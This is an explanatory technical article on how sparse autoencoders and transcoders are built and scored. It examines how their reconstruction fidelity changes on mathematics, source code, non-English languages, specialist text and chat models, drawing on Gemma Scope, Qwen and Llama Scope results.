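# How well sparse autoencoders and transcoders hold up on code, mathematics, other languages and chat

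## How sparse stand-ins are built, swapped in and scored

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train to imitate one part of a language model in a more readable form. A language model represents each word of its input as a long list of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites such a list as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder replaces a whole layer, again using only a few dictionary items at a time. Many of the items respond to something recognisable, such as Polish surnames, so both tools are now common in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from the computations inside it.

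Both tools are approximations, so a researcher who uses a stand-in to draw conclusions about a model relies on it behaving like the model on the text being studied. The usual evidence that it does is an average score over general web text, which is mostly English and similar to the stand-in's training text. People then apply the tools to proofs, programs, other languages, medical questions and conversations with chat assistants. Whether the average score holds for those uses depends partly on how the tools are built and what the scores measure.

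### Activations, the residual stream and MLP layers

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. At each stage of the computation, it produces a vector, called an activation, for each token. An activation contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack in terms of a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Each part reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. At any depth, therefore, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the parts before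 that point. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP works on each token by itself. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, puts each neuron through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. For one layer of a standard transformer, writing x for the stream:

x_mid = x_in + Attention(x_in)

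x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a typical neuron fires on many unrelated kinds of input. The common explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) also gives, is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. SAEs and transcoders are attempts to separate the concepts again.

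### The SAE equations

An SAE rests on the assumption that an activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large stock. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the open suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In their notation an SAE takes an activation x with n entries and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

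x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has M rows, with M much larger than n, so f(x) is a list of M numbers, one for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets nearly all of them to zero and leaves the rest positive. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each positive number by that feature's direction (a column of W_dec), then adds the results and a constant vector to give the reconstruction x̂. Gemma Scope's dictionaries hold between about 16,000 and one million features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4.

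Designs differ mainly in σ. The early choice was ReLU, which zeroes negative numbers and keeps positive ones, together with a training penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) to hold most of them at zero. That penalty has a side effect, as Gao and colleagues point out: it also shrinks the activations that ought to be large. Their own design, TopK, keeps the k largest numbers and discards the others. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold and zeroes any number below it. Training then minimises, on average over the training tokens,

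‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the active features and λ sets the price of each one. No labels enter into it. The Gemma Scope SAEs each trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens.

The choice of σ affects how a poor fit on unfamiliar text shows up. A TopK dictionary uses k features on every token, so a poor fit appears entirely as reconstruction error. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the number of active features can also change, so comparing only reconstruction error can miss part of the difference.

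### What a transcoder does differently

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder and a different target. An SAE on an MLP's output receives MLP(x) and has to reproduce MLP(x). A transcoder receives x, the input to the layer, and has to produce MLP(x). Dunefsky and Chlenski, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

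where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z(x) its list of feature activations and the last term an L1 penalty. An SAE needs the original layer to run first and then redescribes the result. A transcoder runs instead of the layer.

Transcoders make it easier to trace which earlier features drive a feature after an MLP. With SAEs, the path runs through thousands of neurons, and an experiment on one input, such as one with a Polish surname, doesn't show whether an English surname would have the same effect. With transcoders, leaving attention aside, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later layer is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

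Claims about "every input" are also subject to whatever error the transcoder makes on inputs unlike its training text. Even on ordinary text, evidence is mixed on whether transcoders make larger errors than SAEs. Dunefsky and Chlenski found transcoders equal to or better than SAEs on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, however, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders added more loss than MLP-output SAEs with the same number of active features. They list several possible reasons for the discrepancy, including differences in training method and an implementation error on either side.

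Two variants come up often. A skip transcoder adds a linear term W_skip x to the output, so that the features need not spend themselves on whatever part of the MLP is simply linear. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor suite for the Gemma 3 models, train skip transcoders on every layer. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature write to later layers as well as its own. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, the features at layer ℓ have activations a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ), and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output is a sum over the layer and all those before it:

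ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

### Splicing in, at one site or at many

To test a stand-in, researchers run the model on a text up to the chosen site, replace the activation there with the stand-in's reconstruction, and let the rest of the model run on it. They then compare the predictions with those of the unmodified model.

How much loss a stand-in adds depends on where it is spliced in. Earlier layers affect later ones only through the residual stream, so an error there affects everything downstream. A single MLP contributes a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in the whole. Consistent with this, Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs added more loss than MLP or attention SAEs, even though each type failed to reconstruct about the same share of variance.

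Replacing many sites at once is a much harder test. Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder supplies every MLP output. Each layer after the first replacement receives a stream that contains reconstruction errors. The transcoder's training inputs had no such errors, and they can compound from layer to layer. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were all prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is not an agreement rate over ordinary text, but it is still far lower than single-site scores would suggest.

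To study individual prompts, the same group uses a "local" replacement model. It adds back the reconstruction error at each layer for that one prompt and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. These changes guarantee that its outputs match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. The error terms contain whatever the features failed to capture, and they will contain more of it on text that suits the dictionary badly. Ameisen and colleagues instead check the mechanism by perturbing features and comparing how the replacement and original models respond.

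### The scores

One family of scores measures how close the reconstruction comes to the activation. Writing E for the average over tokens and x̄ for the mean activation:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Always predicting the mean activation scores 0, and a reconstruction worse than that scores below 0. The second term on its own is the fraction of variance unexplained. For a transcoder, the target is MLP(x) instead of x. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) puts the variance of the error in the numerator, so an error that is the same on every token doesn't lower the score.

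Explained variance measures error relative to the spread of the activations around their mean, and both can change with the text. Activations on a narrow corpus may be less spread out than those on general web text, in which case the same absolute error lowers the score more. A drop in explained variance can therefore come from larger errors, a smaller spread, or both.

Explained variance also ignores what the model does with the activation. An error in a direction that later layers hardly use counts the same as an equally large error in one they depend on. The second family of scores deals with this by splicing the reconstruction in and measuring cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Let CE(x) be the loss of the untouched model, CE(x̂) the loss with the reconstruction spliced in,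 and CE(0) the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. Then

loss added = CE(x̂) − CE(x)

loss recovered = 1 − [CE(x̂) − CE(x)] / [CE(0) − CE(x)]

Loss recovered is 0% for an SAE that always outputs zeros and 100% for a perfect one, so it looks like a score out of 100.

An example shows why it should not be read that way. Take an SAE that learned from Mistral-7B, an open base model (one that has had pretraining only), and splice it into the middle of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chat model made from it. On general text, leaving out a few abnormally long activations, the clean loss is 1.70 nats, the spliced loss is 1.80 and the loss with zeros is 10.37. So

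loss added = 1.80 − 1.70 = 0.10 nats

loss recovered = 1 − 0.10 / (10.37 − 1.70) = 1 − 0.10 / 8.67 = 98.85%

The score is high mainly because the denominator, 8.67 nats, is so large. A loss of 10.37 nats is what a model would get by assigning equal probability to about 32,000 tokens, the size of Mistral's vocabulary. Deleting the residual stream mid-model therefore reduces the model to guessing, and almost any reconstruction will undo most of that damage. An SAE that added a full nat of loss instead of 0.10 would cut the typical probability on the correct token to 37% of what it was and still score 88%. If the baseline were only 0.50 nats worse than the clean model, an SAE that added 0.10 nats would score 80%. The splice that recovered 98.85% of the loss explained only 60.9% of the variance.

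Gao and colleagues make the same criticism of their own result. Their 16-million-feature SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss against the zero baseline, but with the SAE spliced in, the model's loss matches that of a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer the compute equivalent as a measure. It is much easier to interpret, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for the model in question, which few people outside the developer know.

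Other baselines harm the model less. Dunefsky and Chlenski compare against a model whose MLP output is fixed at its average, and removing one MLP does much less harm than removing the residual stream. Percentages of loss recovered are therefore hard to compare across sites or baselines, and loss added in nats is usually a safer measure. But added loss can also mislead in chat models, because splicing in an SAE can lower the loss on the user's part of a conversation. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this happens because chat training does not teach a model to predict what users write.

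All these numbers need a measure of sparsity next to them, since reconstruction gets easier as more features take part. The usual one is

L0 = E‖f(x)‖₀

the average number of features active on a token. Developers train several SAEs at different values of L0 and plot fidelity against it. A good position on that plot does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note the degenerate case: with unlimited width, an SAE could keep a separate feature for every possible activation, reconstruct perfectly with one active feature, and explain nothing.

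Lieberum and colleagues computed their main scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens in all, from the same distribution as the training text. McDougall and colleagues used the same setup and metrics for the successor suite, but noted that researchers still have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. The main score for a published dictionary is therefore normally an average over text like its training data, so rare kinds of token have little effect on it.

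### Why the training text leaves its mark

A dictionary has a fixed number of places, and the training loss is an average over tokens. Suppose a feature would be useful on a fraction p of the training tokens, and that on those tokens it would lower the squared error by g. Since each activation costs λ, including the feature lowers the average loss by roughly

p(g − λ)

This treats features as independent, which they are not, but it shows that features used more often have an advantage. A feature that is useful on one token in a hundred thousand needs ten thousand times the net benefit per use to compete with one that is useful on one token in ten. Features for common English phrases will therefore tend to displace those that matter only in organic chemistry or in Finnish, even if the language model relies heavily on the rarer features when it processes such text.

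O'Neill and colleagues make this argument against general-purpose SAEs, citing an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list all the London boroughs when asked, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Making an SAE larger does not solve the problem by itself, because training may leave the added features unused. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive, meaning they fired at least once over a long stretch of text.

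Sparsity also favors combining directions that usually occur together in the training text, because one feature for the pair uses one activation where two separate features would use two. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that wide SAEs use part of their capacity for such frequent combinations instead of new directions. A combined feature matches neither direction in text where the two occur separately.

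This is not enough to predict how large the loss will be on a given kind of text. Specialist writing consists largely of ordinary grammar, punctuation and common words, for which a general dictionary has plenty of features. Some technical text is also so repetitive that it may be easy to reconstruct.

### A change of text and a change of model

A stand-in may be applied to text or to a language model that differs from what it was trained on. If only the text changes, as when an SAE trained on English web pages is applied to Python or Portuguese, the model's weights stay the same. The activations contain a new mixture of directions, however, and some of these may be missing from the SAE's dictionary. If further training has changed the model's weights, even the same text produces different activations. Directions may have rotated or changed in strength, and new ones may have appeared.

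An SAE applied to a new model takes that model's activation as both its input and its target, so it can do well as long as the directions it learned on the old model still span the new activations. A transcoder, however, has learned to copy a particular layer of the old model. If further training changes what that layer computes, a perfect copy of the old layer is wrong by exactly the amount of the change, even on inputs similar to those the transcoder was trained on.

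Using a chat model usually involves both changes. The weights differ from the base model's, and the text now includes a user's question, a reply that the model wrote itself and special tokens marking the turns. To train SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues ran it on the ordinary pretraining documents with chat markers added around them, which changes the model but barely changes the text. They then tested the SAEs on replies that the chat model had generated. McDougall and colleagues train on such replies, starting from the base model's SAEs. If a base-model SAE scores badly on a chat model's replies, we can't tell from the score alone whether the text or the weights are responsible. Running the base model over the same replies would isolate the effect of the text, and running the chat model over web pages would isolate the effect of the weights.

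## Mathematics, code and parliamentary text: Gemma Scope on subsets of the Pile

In the simplest case, only the text changes and the language model stays the same. Lieberum and colleagues tested this in their 2024 evaluation of Gemma Scope. They spliced SAEs into Gemma 2 2B and 9B while the models processed different parts of the Pile, a public corpus that combines text from sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. The SAEs increased loss least on mathematics exercises and most on European Parliament proceedings. The models are small by current standards, but few other published experiments compare SAE fidelity on code, mathematics and ordinary prose.

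### The experiment

The SAEs were trained on Gemma 2's activations on text similar to Gemma 1's pretraining data. Lieberum and colleagues describe this text as predominantly English. The Pile is a different dataset, but large pretraining corpora tend to share sources and usually include some mathematics and code. A good score on the GitHub subset would therefore not show that an SAE works on a kind of text that was absent from its training data.

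The SAEs had about 65,000 features for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B model. The researchers tested three sites in each: attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They used eight subsets of the Pile:

- English Wikipedia
- OpenWebText2 (web pages)
- arXiv (scientific preprints)
- FreeLaw (American court opinions)
- Hacker News (online discussion)
- GitHub (source code)
- DeepMind Mathematics
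- Europarl

For each subset they plotted loss added against L0, using SAEs trained at several levels of sparsity.

In the text of Gemma Scope, the researchers identify only the best and worst subsets. The other six, including GitHub, fall in between. The paper plots the results for each subset as curves on a logarithmic axis from 0.001 to 1 nat and gives no table of values. A gap of a tenth of the axis's height is a factor of two in loss added, so curves that look close can differ considerably. The researchers did not test the Pile's biomedical papers or Stack Exchange, its other large source of programming text.

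### Is mathematics easy because it is formulaic?

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the mathematics subset, DeepMind Mathematics, may be easy because it is especially formulaic. The exercises are indeed formulaic, since a program writes them from templates, such as a request to solve an equation or find a remainder, then fills in the numbers and adds a short answer with no working. One sequence of 1,024 tokens can hold dozens of these exercises.

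Templates could lower the added loss in two ways, and only the first would mean that the SAE had done a better job. Templates repeat the same words in the same order, so the activations may need only a few features, which would let a sparse dictionary reconstruct them accurately. Templates also make the text easy to predict, so after a few exercises the model can be almost certain of the next word and can still predict it well when the reconstruction is poor.

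Loss added can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is the only fidelity score that Gemma Scope reports by subset. Squared error would help, because it should be lower on the exercises than on Wikipedia if the SAEs really reconstruct the exercises better, but need not be if the exercises are merely predictable. Explained variance is less useful here, because activations may also vary less on templated text.

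Another test would reword the exercises in many ways while keeping the calculations the same. If the added loss then rose to the level seen on other English text, the templates would be the likely cause. If it stayed low, the SAEs might have seen a lot of similar mathematics in training. Lieberum and colleagues offer their explanation only as a possibility and don't report testing it. It is plausible, but the data fit the alternatives equally well.

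Whatever the cause, the result tells us little about mathematical reasoning. Consider an exercise of 40 tokens, two of which are the answer. Most of the rest are template words or digits that the program picked at random. Nobody can predict a random digit, so the best a model can do is to give every digit about the same probability. The SAE has to preserve the information that a digit comes next, but not which one. Only the answer requires calculation. Suppose that the SAE adds 0.02 nats on each of the other 38 tokens and a full nat on each answer token. Then

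loss added = (38 × 0.02 + 2 × 1) / 40 = 0.069 nats

The typical probability of the correct two-token answer has fallen to e^−2, or 14%, of what it was, even though this average looks small. These numbers are invented, but an average over whole exercises cannot rule them out.

In proofs and long worked solutions, a symbol may get its meaning hundreds of tokens before the model needs it, and each step depends on earlier ones. Loss added also doesn't measure how mistakes build up. Researchers compute it by giving the model the correct preceding text at every token, so an error at one step never reaches the next. When a model writes its own solution, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose that a splice causes a failure at one step in fifty, that the failures are independent and that the model never corrects itself. A 30-step argument then contains no failures with probability 0.98^30,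 or about 55%. To measure this effect, researchers would have to let the spliced model write solutions and count how many reach the right answer.

The arXiv subset is closer to real mathematics, but it mixes mathematics with physics, computer science and a lot of ordinary academic English. Finished papers also leave out most of the trial and error that a model produces when it works through a problem.

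### Is Europarl hard because the SAEs learned from English?

Europarl contains parliamentary proceedings in many European languages. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that the SAEs do badly on it because their training text was mostly English. This fits the earlier argument that training favours frequently useful features.

Europarl differs from the other subsets in genre as well as language. It consists of formal political speech, which may need its own features. Gemma 2 may also be less certain of its predictions outside English, which would change how much a given reconstruction error increases the model's loss. Tokenisers often split words in less common languages into more pieces, so a per-token average covers different units in each language.

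Europarl contains translations of the same debates, so a researcher could separate the effect of language from that of genre by scoring the SAEs on the English version of a set of speeches and then on the Finnish one. If the English speeches scored about as well as Wikipedia, genre could not explain the poor result on Europarl. Lieberum and colleagues give one curve per site and model for Europarl as a whole, which does not allow this comparison.

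Even a clear gap between languages would not show that the SAE's training text was responsible, because the language model might represent some languages in a way that is harder to rebuild from a few features. One test would be to train a second SAE on the same model with a multilingual mix, keeping the number of features and training tokens the same. If the training text is responsible, most of the gap should disappear. The Europarl curve is at most suggestive, and later experiments that score English-trained SAEs on separate languages provide better evidence.

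### Why loss added is hard to compare between kinds of text

Some text is more predictable than other text, so the clean loss varies between subsets. Loss added subtracts the clean loss, which might seem to put the subsets on an equal footing. It does so only in part. At a given position, let r be the true distribution of the next token, p the unmodified model's prediction and q its prediction with the SAE spliced in. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(r‖q) is the average extra loss from predicting with q when the tokens really follow r. In expectation,

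loss added = KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p)

The unpredictability of the text itself has cancelled out, but the loss that an error adds still depends on how certain the model was. If the unmodified model predicts perfectly, then p = r and the last term is zero. For small errors, the added loss is then about half the variance, weighted by p, of the errors in the logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). If p puts nearly all its weight on one token, this variance is close to zero even when the errors themselves are not.

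For example, if two next tokens are equally likely and the SAE shifts the log-odds between them by 1, up or down with equal chance, the loss rises by 0.12 nats. If one token has a probability of 99.9% and the other 0.1%, the same shifts add only 0.0005 nats. A mediocre SAE can therefore score very well on a corpus full of nearly certain tokens.

The term KL(r‖p) causes a different problem when the model predicts a text badly. A splice may then move the model's predictions closer to the truth, which makes the loss added negative. This is how an SAE can lower the loss on users' messages to a chat model. The same could happen to a smaller degree on any subset that the model predicts poorly, and loss added would then understate how much the splice had changed the model's behaviour. The divergence KL(p‖q) avoids the problem because it compares the model's predictions before and after the splice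 and does not depend on which token actually came next. It is not difficult to compute, and McDougall and colleagues include it in the training objective when they fine-tune some of their SAEs.

Converting the results to loss recovered doesn't help, because that percentage also depends on the clean loss. If deleting the activation raises the loss to 10.4 nats on every text, an SAE that adds 0.1 nats scores 99.0% on text with a clean loss of 0.5 nats and 98.7% on text with a clean loss of 2.5 nats.

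Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the sequence. For SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that error rises rapidly from near zero over the first few tokens. In the residual stream it keeps rising and gradually levels off, while for MLP outputs it peaks at around the tenth token. If each text started a new sequence, a collection of short texts would look easier to reconstruct than a collection of long ones.

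L0 can also complicate the comparison. The same Gemma Scope SAE might average 50 active features on Wikipedia and 80 on Europarl. Comparing the two curves at an L0 of 50 would then mean comparing different SAEs, with the sparser one representing Europarl. That is reasonable for finding out what a given level of sparsity can achieve on each text, but someone using one particular SAE needs to know how its own loss and L0 change.

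A fair comparison would therefore test one SAE on all the texts, using sequences of equal length, and report its L0, squared error, explained variance and KL(p‖q) on each, along with the clean loss and the loss the SAE adds. It would also compare tokens on which the unmodified model was about equally certain, which would remove much of the advantage of predictable text.

A baseline within each subset would help. Gemma Scope covers two sizes of model, so a researcher could test whether Gemma 2 9B with an SAE spliced in still predicts GitHub better than the unmodified 2B model does, and repeat the test on Europarl. This would be a rough version of the compute equivalent that Gao and colleagues prefer. An SAE of the same size and sparsity trained on the target text would be another baseline, showing how much of the loss comes from the choice of training text.

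Such detailed scores need more data than an overall average. When Lieberum and colleagues measured the added loss separately at each position, the results were too noisy to establish the effect of position reliably. Their usual sample of 2,048 sequences provides only 2,048 tokens at each position. A separate score for exercise answers, or for variable names in programs, would have the same problem on a small sample.

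### What newer suites measure

McDougall and colleagues trained the successor suite on text from Gemma 3's own pretraining distribution, so the SAEs no longer depend on an older model's data mix. They also evaluated on text from that distribution, and they report no separate scores for code, mathematics or individual languages. They compare results by sparsity, dictionary width and design. They hope the suite will help with open problems such as which algorithm Gemma 3 4B uses for addition and what happens when a model reasons step by step. Both problems involve text for which an overall average is a poor guide to how well the SAEs work.

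In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a suite of SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models and some layers of the 8B model. They trained the SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content, and set aside a tenth of their sample, about a billion tokens, for evaluation. This is nearly 500 times the text used for Gemma Scope's main scores. A sample that large gives a very precise average, but only for FineWeb-Edu text. The evaluation has no separate score for mathematics or code.

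With the dictionary size fixed and the scores averaged over layers, He and colleagues found that L0 had little effect on explained variance, but the model's predictions generally recovered better at a higher L0. This is a reason to use more than one measure when comparing domains, since explained variance alone could miss a similar difference between two kinds of text.

Alibaba's own Qwen Team released a larger suite, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), with TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team trained them on in-house pretraining data. Its description of the training doesn't give reconstruction scores or the proportions of code, mathematics and different languages, so outside users can't tell from it how much of a given kind of text the SAEs were trained on.

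| Suite | Language models | Text used to train the SAEs | Text behind the fidelity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Like Gemma 1's pretraining data | The same distribution, plus eight Pile subsets |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Like Gemma 3's pretraining data, with chat data for the chat models | Gemma 3's pretraining distribution, unless noted |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | FineWeb-Edu | Held-out FineWeb-Edu |
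| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | In-house pretraining data | No scores in the description of training |

The Qwen Team also applies its SAEs to mathematics in a way that depends on their fidelity there. *Qwen-Scope* proposes a method for finding redundancy in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to test models. The method records which features are active on the last token of each question. It treats each feature as a small capability and counts a benchmark as redundant if many of its questions activate the same features. The paper gives the example of two word problems that ask for a percentage, one about spools of thread and the other about socks. The calculation has the same form in both.

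This works only if the SAE has features for the mathematical structure of a problem. If it lacks them, two problems that need different methods could activate the same features, and the benchmark would look more redundant than it is. Features for surface details, such as socks and thread, could cause the opposite mistake by making problems that need the same method look different. The number of active features would not reveal either mistake, since it is fixed in a TopK SAE. One check would be to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see whether the model still solves the problems. If its accuracy fell sharply, the active features would be missing something that the model needs.

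### Source code

Direct measurements of SAE fidelity on source code are scarce. The 2024 experiment includes curves for GitHub, but they cover the whole subset at once, including many programming languages, comments, licence notices and configuration settings. The curves therefore don't provide a separate figure for a single language such as Python.

Code has a similar problem to mathematics exercises. Indentation, closing brackets and repeated names are often easy to predict, but whether a program works depends on a few choices. If a splice makes the model choose the wrong variable once in a long function, the average loss may barely change even though the function now fails. Researchers can run programs, so they could ask a model to write a set of functions with and without the SAE spliced in, and compare how many pass the same tests.

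The weights of Gemma Scope and the Gemma 2 models are public, so anyone planning to use one of these SAEs on code can first measure its squared error, L0 and KL(p‖q) on a few thousand sequences of that code, without training a new SAE.

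## English-trained SAEs on seven other languages and on specialist text

The Gemma Scope experiment combined all of Europarl's languages in one curve. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on English web pages and scored it separately on seven other languages, chemistry problems and United Nations debates. It explained 72% of the variance on similar pages, 57% on Dutch and 35% on Japanese. They then recovered most of the difference by adding about a thousand features, which gives some evidence of what the SAE had been missing.

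### Scores by language

The SAE reads the residual stream after the 24th layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba. Koriagin and colleagues trained it on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that He and colleagues later used for their Qwen3 suite. They used a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active features varies by token but averages 50. For evaluation they replaced this rule with fixed thresholds like those in JumpReLU, so L0 can vary between texts.

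The last column of the table gives the score after they added features for the text in question, a method explained below.

| Text | Explained variance | L0 | Explained variance with added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English web text | 0.719 | 50 | – |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 56 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 47 | 0.716 |
| Dutch | 0.568 | 48 | 0.744 |
| German | 0.559 | 52 | 0.733 |
| Italian | 0.543 | 53 | 0.742 |
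| Portuguese | 0.532 | 54 | 0.735 |
| Polish | 0.510 | 52 | 0.748 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 57 | 0.725 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 58 | 0.695 |

The SAE leaves 28% of the variance unexplained on general English text and 65% on Japanese. It also uses more features per token on Japanese, so the gap would probably be wider at equal L0.

The order roughly follows how much each language resembles English. Dutch and German are closely related to English, Italian and Portuguese share much of its vocabulary and alphabet, and Japanese shares little of either. How common each language is on the web does not explain the order, since Russian and Japanese pages outnumber Dutch ones. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that Japanese gained most from the added features because of its writing system and its distance from English.

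Seven languages are too few to separate the effect of script from those of vocabulary and grammar. Polish and Russian are both Slavic and use different alphabets, but they also differ in many other ways. Serbian allows a cleaner test because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 to compare the features that 300 sentences activated in Gemma 3 27B. The number of features active on both versions of a sentence, divided by the number active on at least one, averaged 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic. Changing the script therefore changed the active features less than changing the language did. This suggests that the alphabet alone is not the main reason for the low score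 on Russian, although the comparison used a different model and measured feature overlap rather than reconstruction error.

The seven-language comparison also varies the kind of text slightly. The Russian text comes from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web collection without FineWeb-Edu's educational filter, so unfiltered English pages would have been a closer reference. Koriagin and colleagues also don't report squared errors, so some of the differences in explained variance could come from how widely activations spread in each language.

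### Specialist English

The SAE does no better on the chemistry text than on Dutch, even though the chemistry text is in English. On the UN debates, which are formal diplomatic speech in English, explained variance falls by only 0.026. This suggests that the poor result on Europarl is better explained by its languages than by its genre, although the two experiments used different models and SAEs.

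A smaller spread of activations could explain part of the drop on chemistry, because the text is narrow and predictable. It comes from CAMEL, a collection of problems and solutions that language models wrote. The predictability also shows in Qwen's loss with the SAE spliced in, which is 0.935 nats on chemistry and 2.385 on general text. Chemistry would look like the easiest text in the study if spliced loss were the only measure.

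### Llama Scope barely drops on Russian

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the tests with an SAE they had not trained, taken from Llama Scope, a public suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It also reads the residual stream at layer 24. It explains 0.672 of the variance on general text, 0.668 on the UN debates and 0.657 on Russian. The drop on Russian is 0.015, compared with 0.264 for the Qwen SAE. But on chemistry the Llama Scope SAE explains 0.551, a drop of 0.121, which is nearly as large as the Qwen SAE's 0.148.

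The training corpora may be the reason. Llama Scope's training text, according to He and colleagues, is SlimPajama, which mixes web pages with code, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. SlimPajama is derived from a collection whose Wikipedia part covers about 20 languages, including Russian. It is still mostly English, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama Scope's training data as English-skewed. FineWeb-Edu should contain even less Russian, because its makers selected for English pages. A small amount of Russian may have been enough for Llama Scope to learn the most useful Russian features.

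That explanation is plausible, but comparing two SAEs is not enough to establish it, because they differ in language model, training method and relative layer depth as well as training text (Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32). Llama may represent Russian with more of the directions it uses for English. The general text was also closer to the Qwen SAE's training data than to Llama Scope's, which lowers Llama Scope's baseline and makes its drop look smaller. The comparison shows that an SAE trained on mostly English text need not do badly on Russian. Training matched SAEs on each corpus for both models would show whether the corpus is responsible.

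Explained variance is also hard to compare between models because a few enormous activations can dominate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the unexplained fraction into a part along the direction with the most variance and a part for everything else. If w is the share of total variance along that direction, then

unexplained fraction = w × (unexplained fraction along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained fraction of the rest)

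An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs explain 99.96% of all variance but leave 33.0% of the remaining variance unexplained. The ratio between the two unexplained shares is nearly 900, which puts w at about 99.9%. Koriagin and colleagues report a score of only 0.719 for the same model, so they probably excluded the largest activations or worked where these matter less. They don't describe how they handled them. *Qwen-Scope* filters such activations out during training. Comparing texts within one model is safer than comparing 0.719 for Qwen with 0.672 for Llama, as long as these activations are handled the same way for each text.

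### Training a second SAE on the first one's errors

Koriagin and colleagues call their repair SAE Boost. It leaves the original SAE unchanged and works as follows:

1. Run the language model on the target text, such as Russian, and collect its activations x.
2. Pass each activation through the original SAE to get the reconstruction x̂, and calculate the error e = x − x̂.
3. Train a second, much smaller SAE that receives x and has to predict e. Its output is ê = W_res σ(V_res x + b_res), where V_res and W_res are its encoder and decoder matrices.
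4. At evaluation, add the two outputs, so that the new reconstruction is x̂ + ê.

Koriagin and colleagues trained the second SAE on one billion tokens of the target text. It has 1,024 features, about five of which are active on an average token of Russian. Its decoder has no constant term, so it adds exactly zero when no features are active.

Both encoders take the same input x, so the pair is mathematically equivalent to a single SAE with 1,024 more features. Unlike in ordinary SAE training, the old features stay fixed while the new ones learn to reconstruct only the remaining error. The addition enlarges Llama Scope's dictionary of about 33,000 features by 3%.

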